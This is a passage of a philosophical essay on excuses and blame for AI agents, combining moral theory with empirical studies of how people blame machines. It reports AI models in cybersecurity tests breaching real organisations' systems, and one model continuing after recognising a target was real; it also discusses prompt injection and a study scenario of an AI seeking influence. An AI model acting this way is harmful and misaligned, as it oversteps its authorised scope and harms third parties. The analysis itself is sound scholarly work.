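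Strawson holds that someone excused by the plea "He didn't know" is still a fully responsible agent. The legal philosopher John Gardner goes further in *The Mark of Responsibility* (2003), arguing that only a responsible agent can offer an excuse. He thinks that to be responsible, in the most basic sense, is to be able to explain what one did by the reasons one really had, and that an excuse is an explanation of this kind. Someone who offers one admits that her reasons for acting weren't good enough, but says that she acted on a belief or an emotion that she had good reason to have.

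Gardner's example comes from English murder trials in the early 1990s of women who had killed abusive partners. Some of them could have pleaded diminished responsibility by giving psychiatric evidence of what the abuse had done to them. Their supporters wanted them to plead provocation, which was harder to establish, although either plea would have reduced the verdict to manslaughter. A woman pleading provocation had to show that it was reasonable for her to become so angry, whereas diminished responsibility required only that her mind was disturbed. Gardner thinks these women had good reason to prefer the harder plea, because it allowed them to explain themselves as sane adults. *Excuses and Responsibility* (2008), a short discussion of his view, notes that it is deeply shameful to be regarded as a non-agent.

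A company defending its software has no such reason to prefer one plea to the other. It can excuse the agent as having made an understandable mistake or exempt it as only a program, choosing whichever plea does the company less harm. It can also offer both as alternatives, as lawyers do. But if we accept that the agent is exempt from every kind of blame, the excuse has no blame to remove.

People also make excuses for agents that are far from fully responsible. When a dog knocks over a child, its owner may say that the dog didn't mean to. The owner assumes that the dog could have been hostile, and that the child's parents would then have thought differently of it, though perhaps without resenting it. So an excuse presupposes only that the response it is meant to prevent would otherwise have been appropriate, not that the agent has every kind of responsibility. Someone who excuses an AI agent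 for deleting a file may be assuming only that it could have been reckless, and is to that extent treating it as a participant.

Sometimes talk of fault is figurative. If the heating fails and an engineer says that it isn't the thermostat's fault, she means that we should repair the wiring. We can usually tell whether the talk is figurative by asking what the speaker would think if the excuse turned out to be false. If the thermostat is at fault after all, the engineer will replace it and think no worse of it. But if an AI agent turns out to have known that the files it deleted were the only copies, many users would want it fixed and would also think worse of it.

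### Four pleas and how to check them

To judge a person's excuse, we often have to rely on what that person and any witnesses tell us. The AI agent that deleted a user's files may have left a log of everything it read and wrote, and engineers can rerun the task with one thing changed. They would have to do this many times, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

Ignorance is the simplest plea. Perhaps a colleague labelled the folder "duplicates" when it held the only copies. The plea is true if the label misled the agent and the agent had no good reason to doubt it. Engineers can check the log to see whether the agent read the label, and perhaps whether it also saw something that should have made it suspicious, such as the user editing the files an hour before. They can then correct the label and repeat the task. If the agent still deletes the files, ignorance does not explain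 the original deletion.

The agent may instead have had conflicting instructions, with the user telling it to keep everything and her employer telling it to clear the disk by midnight. Strawson's version of this plea is "They left him no alternative", which is true if every option would have done some harm and the agent took one of the least harmful. The first thing to check is the agent's permissions, because if it could have stopped and asked someone, it had an alternative. Strawson also says that the person who makes this plea caused the injury reluctantly. Engineers can't easily test a machine for reluctance, but they can add a harmless option and see whether the agent takes it.

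For Strawson, "He wasn't himself" is a temporary exemption rather than an excuse. He says we normally deal with a person under normal stresses, and so respond differently to what he does under abnormal ones. Suppose an AI agent deletes files after a long and peculiar conversation that has moved it away from its usual persona. The plea is true only if the agent rarely does this in ordinary use and something unusual set it off. Engineers can check how often it happens by giving the agent the same task in many fresh conversations. With an openly available model, they could also measure how far its internal activity had moved from its default, as Lu and colleagues did. But the comparison has to be with how people actually use the product. If customers often talk to the agent for hours, long conversations are among its normal stresses, and a tendency to delete files at the end of them is part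 of what the agent is like.

Strawson's other temporary exemption is for someone acting on a hypnotist's suggestion. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is text that steers it, either from a user who coaxes it or from an outsider who hides an instruction in a document the agent will read. The plea is true if this text caused the deletion, which engineers can test by removing the text and repeating the task. It is less clear how much the plea achieves. Suppose a shop assistant empties the till. If he was hypnotised, he wasn't himself. If he was shown a forged letter from the owner, he has the excuse of ignorance. If a stranger just told him to do it, he has neither plea, although the stranger is also to blame. An agent that obeys any command it finds looks like the third assistant. But if it cannot tell its user's instructions from words in a file, it lacks an ability the shop assistant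 has, which is a reason to exempt it in this one respect. A user who coaxed the agent into the deletion has little to complain about either way.

Someone who thinks machines are exempt from all blame still has a reason to make these checks. An agent that deleted files because of a wrong label will probably be safe once the labels are corrected, but one that would have deleted them anyway won't be.

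### Three breaches during safety tests

A real case shows how much the details matter. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed led to the breaches. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. When their search led them to real systems, the models treated these as part of the exercise.

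This is a familiar kind of plea of ignorance. Gardner imagines someone who wanders onto a film set, takes a staged fight for a real one, and injures an actor in what he thinks is self-defence. The models made the opposite mistake and took real targets for staged ones. A closer comparison would be an actor who stabs a colleague because the props department has assured him that a sharp knife is blunt. He has an excellent excuse at first, but it no longer covers him if he continues after seeing blood.

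How the models responded to evidence that the targets were real therefore matters a great deal, and their responses differed. An internal research model treated the systems it reached as simulated for most of its run, then noticed that one had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped. Its ignorance excuses much of what it did before that, though Anthropic says that even this model went further than the company would have wanted.

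The plea is weaker for Claude Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that what it was planning would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed the worry because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and because it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training text ends at some point, so a later date might well look strange to it, but this is poor evidence that nothing it touches is real. Mythos 5 never reconsidered, and its code ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that it did not know existed. On Gardner's account, a mistaken belief excuses only if the agent had adequate grounds for it. The model's grounds were weak, and it had already understood what would follow if it was wrong. Anthropic says that the lengths the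 model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, attacked the same organisation in four separate runs and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later gives this as the explanation for every run in which a model recognised a real system and carried on, which goes somewhat beyond the two cases it describes. Even where the explanation is right, the model no longer thought that there was nobody to harm. At most, it thought that the company had agreed to the attack. A human security tester might believe that too, since companies do hire people to attack their systems, but he would expect to have been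 told so. Opus 4.7 had been told that everything was simulated. Once it found that this was false, it had less reason to trust its other assumptions about what it was allowed to do.

All of this relies on the models' written reasoning, which does not always include what influenced them. It is fairly good evidence here because much of it counts against the models, but Anthropic interpreted it and has an interest in how people see its products. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The review would include all the transcripts and some access to the models, which could allow reviewers to test the excuse directly by repeating the exercise in a sealed environment while telling the models that they have internet access. Anthropic says only that telling them this might have changed what they did.

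Fortune (2026) left out the excuse when it reported that the models "broke out" of their testing environment. Anthropic says that they used an open path and never deliberately tried to escape. A man who walks through an open door because he thinks it leads to another room of the house has an excuse that a man who forces the lock does not.

If the models have even a partial excuse, more of the blame falls on the people who gave them the false information. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, monitored the tests as they ran, and reviewed the records more thoroughly. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. The earliest breaches happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had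 noticed nothing. Anthropic and Irregular can also plead ignorance, since neither knew the connection was open. But they were testing how well a system could attack other computers, and they could have found out. Their ignorance shows that they meant no harm to the three organisations, but they can still be resented for carelessness.

Anthropic writes that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In a blameless postmortem, engineers look for the causes of a failure without accusing individuals, so that people are willing to report mistakes. This is a sensible way to find a misconfigured connection, but it does not settle who was to blame, and the organisations whose systems the models entered never agreed to set that question aside.

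Anthropic also judges the incidents to be closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' values, though it grants that the distinction isn't sharp. This fits the research model well but Opus 4.7 less well, because an open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it carried on after recognising that the company was real. Its defenders need another plea for that, and might say that its training had made it too intent on finishing whatever task it had.

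### Values that somebody else put there

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a plea of this sort exempts all robots. They notice that people who deny that robots are responsible usually name some capacity robots lack, and that engineers then promise to add it to the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its own values. They think the robot would still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities.

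They rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although nothing in their present psychology distinguishes them, so the difference must lie in their histories.

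Mele's explanation is that Beth's new values are compelled. Roughly, a value is compelled if the person cannot get rid of it or greatly weaken it, and did not arrange this herself. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots, whose designers choose their basic goals. They argue that a robot's ability to learn doesn't change this, because a system that learns by reinforcement needs a reward defined before it can learn anything, and the engineers' choice of reward then guides everything it comes to want. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. They find it hard to imagine a robot doing the same.

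An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing shape human beings, who did not choose them either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters, not whether something outside the agent determined its character. But they also say that a value can be compelled even if no person put it there, which makes it hard to see why the deepest human desires don't count as compelled. Most people could not stop caring about pain or about their children, whatever they decided, and nobody thinks this exempts them. The soldier's son gave up his father's values, but presumably because he had some feeling for other people's suffering that he had not chosen and could not have lost.

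Language models also don't fit the argument well, since further training can change their values. But they usually cannot make lasting changes in themselves, as the mercenary did. This distinguishes them from adult humans, though the difference might disappear if a system could direct its own training.

Altehenger and colleagues reply to the 2019 version of the argument by asking which kind of responsibility it is about. Philosophers who use manipulation cases mostly have in mind basic desert, where someone deserves to suffer blame or punishment simply because of what he did. It does seem unfair to make Beth suffer for values that a brainwasher gave her. If that is all Hakli and Mäkelä mean, Altehenger and colleagues can agree, since their own paper never claimed that Tesber, its profit-seeking taxi, deserves to suffer. If the argument is also about attributability, they reject it. A taxi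 driver who runs a man over to save time is ruthless even if he had no control over becoming so, whether the cause was a bad childhood or evil neuroscientists. Because ruthlessness is a fault, disapproval is fitting.

This seems right about the driver, but Beth's case is harder. Suppose the dean had made her cruel. Her friends would see that she is now cruel, but they might say that this isn't really Beth, because they remember the different values she had before the brainwashers destroyed them. A newly built robot had no earlier character for its engineers to override, so we can't refuse to attribute its conduct to it for this reason. The comparison with Beth works better for a system that someone has tampered with. If a thief stole a well-behaved model and retrained it to cheat people, its former users might reasonably say that the dishonesty was the thief's work and not a trait of the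 model they knew, though they could hardly deny that the retrained version was dishonest.

A damaging upbringing lies between these cases, since it shapes a person's character while it is still forming. Strawson mentions people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their early circumstances, and says seeing them this way tends to move us toward the objective attitude. Many readers sympathize with the murderer Robert Harris because he suffered as a boy. Training may also give a model bad values, but unless the training hurt it, it has no past suffering for us to sympathize with. It is therefore doubtful that knowing how a model became reckless should soften our response to it the way knowing about Harris's childhood softens our response to him.

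The plea from origins removes some kinds of responsibility more easily than others. It doesn't remove attributability, except perhaps where someone has replaced a character that was already there, and it doesn't remove answerability. We can ask a woman who grew up in a strict sect why she won't speak to her brother, and the reasons she gives are hers even if the sect taught them to her. Whether an AI system can answer for its conduct likewise depends on whether its stated reasons influence what it does, not on who built it. On Shoemaker's view, a bad upbringing undermines accountability only by damaging someone's capacity for empathy. The plea is strongest as an objection to harsh treatment, which a person's history may make unfair even if that capacity is intact. But this objection matters little for a machine if nothing we do can make things worse for it.

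The plea is more useful in practice for directing attention to the makers. But responsibility traditionally requires control over what happens and knowledge of it, and Hakli and Mäkelä warn in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that the people who build and use learning machines may have too little of either. They also reject the compromise of assigning a robot part of the responsibility for what it and its users do together, arguing that robots can't have a share if they aren't moral agents. This argument concerns how to divide responsibility for an outcome, so it doesn't rule out the narrower judgement that a system's conduct was ruthless.

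Their worry about makers is serious where nobody could have predicted what a machine would do. But makers often know enough to be at fault without predicting the particular act, just as a dog owner who leaves the gate open is at fault without knowing whom the dog will bite. Blaming the machine in the limited sense that Altehenger and colleagues defend doesn't reduce its makers' blame. As they point out, both can be blameworthy, in the same way that a father who teaches his son to steal is still to blame when the son becomes a thief.

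A maker who offers the plea is also confessing its own part in what the system did. A company that says training gave its system bad priorities is talking about its own work, whereas a lawyer who describes her client's terrible childhood is blaming people who are usually not in court. If Anthropic said that training had made Opus 4.7 too intent on its task to stop, the organisation the model attacked could accept this explanation and ask Anthropic why it had trained the model that way.

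## How people in fact distribute blame to AI systems

Most people who get angry with a machine have never heard of attributability or accountability, but they would be drawing something like the philosophers' distinctions if they disapproved of the machine without wanting to punish it and kept their resentment for its makers. Psychologists usually look for such patterns by having participants read a short invented story, called a vignette, and then rate how wrong an act was or how much blame each party deserves.

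### The same act by an employee, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people in the United States about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company, or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season left many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and answered questions on seven-point scales.

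Participants found the act about equally wrong whoever did it, and whether Jarvis had known mattered most. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less, except perhaps when the robot neither knew about the pollution nor harmed anyone. The difference wasn't due to doubts that a robot could know things, since on the whole participants attributed knowledge to it as readily as to the employee. When Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wording, such as that Jarvis "had information", participants didn't prefer it for the robot.

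People judged the act and the agent separately, which is a small part of the pattern. But the difference in blame was also small, and participants who called the robot's act wrong may have been thinking only of the pollution.

Oddly, people blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when rain prevented the illness. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when someone is actually harmed, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, people blame a machine most readily when the stakes are low. The two also warn that a robot learning from people's blame would be corrected most mildly after its worst results.

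### Who is willing to blame a machine

An average rating of moderate blame for a machine could reflect many people with mixed attitudes, or some people who blame it fully and others who refuse to. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 participants in total, and the results fit the second explanation better. In the stories they used, an AI system turned down a job applicant or decided that a hospital patient with worrying symptoms wasn't urgent. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the organisation using it deserved.

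In some versions, the system gave an openly discriminatory reason, such as that the applicant was a woman. Participants then blamed the developer and the organisation more, but hardly changed how much they blamed the system. Coming from a human recruiter, that reason would be about the clearest evidence of disregard. Participants seem to have treated the system's reason as evidence about the people behind it.

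Blame for the system varied strongly with whether participants thought a machine could be blamed. Lima and colleagues sorted the explanations that participants wrote for their ratings. Participants who wrote that the system had made the decision or was to blame gave it ratings about 1.8 points higher, close to those they gave the humans. Those who wrote that nobody can blame software gave it ratings about 1.4 points lower, which meant almost no blame. This evidence is a little circular, because participants wrote the explanations to justify their ratings, but it is a good reason not to read a middling average as a half-suspended stance.

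Those who blamed the system also blamed its developer slightly more, by about 0.3 points. Lima and colleagues suggest that some people equate the two, or treat the developer like a boss who answers for a subordinate. In a pooled comparison in the same article, however, people who explained their rating of the system without mentioning any human blamed the system more and the humans a little less. Participants also expected less of the system in future. In the largest study, when asked how responsible each party was for making sure the decision was correct, they rated the system 3.3 on average, the developer 4.3 and the hospital 4.9.

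### Responsibility without feeling

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, compared 14 AI systems with 12 other things, including people, animals and a rock. They recruited 975 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and ethnicity, and each rated 13 of the 26 on scales from 0 to 100. The score for what they call moral agency averages ratings of how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

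Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored highest among the machines on moral responsibility, at 55, about level with a chimpanzee. ChatGPT was about level with a cat. An adult human scored 94, a plate scored 9, and every machine scored well below a corporation. The machines scored much lower on the capacity to feel pain and pleasure. A robot puppy called Jennie scored highest among them, at 17, and ChatGPT scored no higher than a rock.

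People therefore grant machines some responsibility while crediting them with almost no feeling. This loosely fits the view that machines are attributable but not accountable. However, the score averages two questions, so the car's high score may mostly mean that it would be terrible for a car to hit someone. People also gave more responsibility to the AI systems they thought had more feeling, so they treat feeling as relevant.

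*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* describes an experiment in which participants reported more anger, shame and fear toward an AI driver than toward a human one, and less sympathy. The researchers attribute the anger partly to people's inability to control the decision. This anger seems closer to Tollon's annoyance with his phone than to a demand that the car acknowledge what it did, but we can't distinguish the two from a rating of how angry someone feels.

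Punishment is harder to assess, and *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) still poses open questions about the public's desire to punish AI. Ladak and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to punish robots that seemed more human, because they attributed more thought to those robots. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), participants in an earlier study held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more. This finding separates responsibility from payment among humans, but doesn't show whether people who blame a machine also want anything done to it.

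### Who chose the harmful means

People treat obedience as a much better excuse for a machine than for a person. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies, with 50 participants in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In every story, someone hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. In some stories, a user tells an AI system to do the hacking (misuse). In others, the user asks it only to make money and the system chooses hacking by itself, as a misaligned system might. In another study, the human and the AI swapped roles. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100.

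| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

An AI that hacks on command gets about half the blame of a human who does the same. People still saw the AI as a cause, rating it 62 for causation and 47 for blame, whereas they rated the obedient human about 85 for both. When the AI chooses to hack on its own, the gap is smaller but remains. Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains this, since people assume that a human could have refused.

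In a further version, the AI also chose its own goal, which was to gain influence over society, and hacked the accounts to pay for it. Its blame rating was 73, the same as when it was only trying to do what the user had asked. If people were responding mainly to quality of will, they should have blamed it more for seeking power than for misplaced helpfulness. They may have considered only who chose the hacking, or not taken the AI's ambition literally.

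Autonomy also affects blame for ordinary robot errors. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, describe an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as the surroundings, and an autonomous one almost as much as a human. But they cite another study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners who seemed to have less agency, so the direction of the effect isn't settled.

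Blame can also depend on how a robot is presented. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), a single robot had two characters, Ping and Pong. When the characters divided the robot between them, 8 of 12 people blamed Pong alone for errors in a sorting task. When they shared it, 8 of 12 blamed both. The same comparison in a second task showed no significant difference, so the evidence is slight.

Some people blame themselves instead of the system. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), the "Laundrobot" made deliberate errors, and some participants laughed nervously, apologised to it and wondered whether their own instructions had been wrong.

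### Whether the machine takes blame from people

Carro and Lagnado came close to testing whether customers who blame a company's software blame the company less. They added to the story a developer who had either skipped security tests on the AI or ignored the results. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the losses, and their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Their ratings of the user fell, most clearly where the AI had chosen the hacking itself.

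The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Where the AI had chosen the hacking, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had made the same innocent request. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they did not have to take blame from one to give it to another. Adding parties to the story seems to make the user look less important.

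People blame users for some chatbot behaviors more than others. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of chatbots that manipulate people, 13 participants held the model responsible for hiding how it reached its answers, 11 held the company responsible, and 2 held the user responsible. But when the chatbot flattered people excessively, 6 held the user responsible, and one explained that users "just blindly trust" the model.

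A jury can't assign fault to software, so jurors who blame an AI system have to assign that fault to another party. Nguyen and colleagues studied how they do this by asking 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and some lost business data. The researchers first taught them to consider lack of care, causation and foreseeability. The participants then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Next they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

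Among 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault at least once. One gave it 65 per cent for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first" and gave the company none. Another gave it a smaller share, saying the company should have taught it better. Blaming the AI correlated only weakly with how far participants thought AI systems can plan and control themselves (0.12) or feel (0.11). Two thirds of participants rated AI systems' capacity for pain and pleasure at zero.

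Three participants each assigned 10 per cent of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15 per cent quite differently.

| After removing the AI | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant: the company takes all of the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Second participant: everyone's share grows in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
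| Third participant: victim and user take more, company less | 25 | 30 | 45 |

If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee, then some of that fault wrongly shifted to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 such judgements (73 per cent). If it is enough for everyone's share to grow in proportion, the victim's or the user's share grew too much in 26 of 95 (27 per cent). The second figure is better evidence that people shift fault in an unexpected way, because American law often divides the share of someone who can't pay in proportion to the other parties' shares. Even in those 26 judgements, some people may simply have changed their minds, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

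The leak can cost victims money, because a victim whose share of the fault rises from 10 to 25 per cent usually recovers that much less in compensation, and under some rules recovers nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless companies and careless users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect from the company if the user can't pay. Joint liability wouldn't help in the 23 judgements where the AI's fault went only to the victim.

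Whether machines take blame from people therefore depends partly on how researchers ask. When participants rate each party separately, blaming the machine reduces the developer's blame little or not at all. When shares must add up to 100, every point given to the machine is taken from someone else, and if the machine is removed, those points don't always go to the company. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, whose participants never blamed property more than its owner, acknowledges that asking about both together may prompt people to compare them, and that people asked about only one might blame it more.

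### What the ratings leave out

All this is weak evidence about resentment. Lima and colleagues use "reactive attitudes" to mean ratings of blame, and deliberately let participants decide what blame is. A rating of 4 might record anger, a judgement of fault or a belief that the machine caused the harm. Participants in the vignette studies were also bystanders to invented events, so they could feel at most indignation, not resentment. Resentment also shows itself over time, which a single rating made a minute after reading a paragraph can't measure. A better study would check whether the patient's daughter is still angry with the booking agent a month later, and whether its apology makes any difference to her.

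The participants came mostly from the United States and Britain. The studies' results conflict. Nguyen and colleagues mention one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

Even consistent results wouldn't show that blaming machines is fitting. If a third of jurors assign fault to an AI, that doesn't make the AI capable of fault, just as the fact that people once put animals on trial doesn't show that a pig can commit a crime. Stuart and Kneer accept that their findings leave open whether such blame is fitting, but add that blame is a social phenomenon and that widespread blame of machines would eventually gain moral and legal significance. They are probably right about the law, which can give effect to a common reaction even if it is mistaken.

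### What designers could do

If a booking agent deserves to be judged for bad priorities but not resented, its designers should make those priorities easy to criticise and resentment less tempting. They could tell patients who set the priorities and how to reach that person, and avoid phrases such as "the system decided", which *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns can help people to rationalise harm. If Ping and Pong are representative, a company that presents one product as a team of characters may unintentionally disperse blame.

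Stedtler and Leventi report that people prefer robots that blame themselves for mistakes to robots that blame a person or the team. This gives companies a commercial reason to build machines that accept blame even though they can't be responsible. Apologetic machines may also harm people other than the user. In a study Stedtler and Leventi describe, men preferred apologetic female voice assistants to apologetic male ones and interrupted the assistants more often than women did. Because the way people treat robots can carry over to how they treat each other, making machines easy to scold may teach users to be rude to women. An assistant that fails to make a booking can avoid both problems by reporting the failure and naming someone who can fix it, without apologizing.

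Hardly any of this advice rests on a direct test. In the studies by Lima and colleagues, giving the system a simple explanation for its decisions, which many people expected to direct blame toward humans, made no difference. Nor did telling participants that the system had learned its rules by itself, which barely changed how autonomous they thought it was. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) compared three versions of an AI-assisted legal decision, with 100 adults in each. But the versions differed at the same time in what the AI did, how much authority the human had and when he could intervene, so a designer couldn't tell from the results which feature to alter. The clinic could learn more by giving half the patients who complain the name of the manager who sets the agent's priorities, then seeing whom they hold responsible and whether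 they are still angry a month later.
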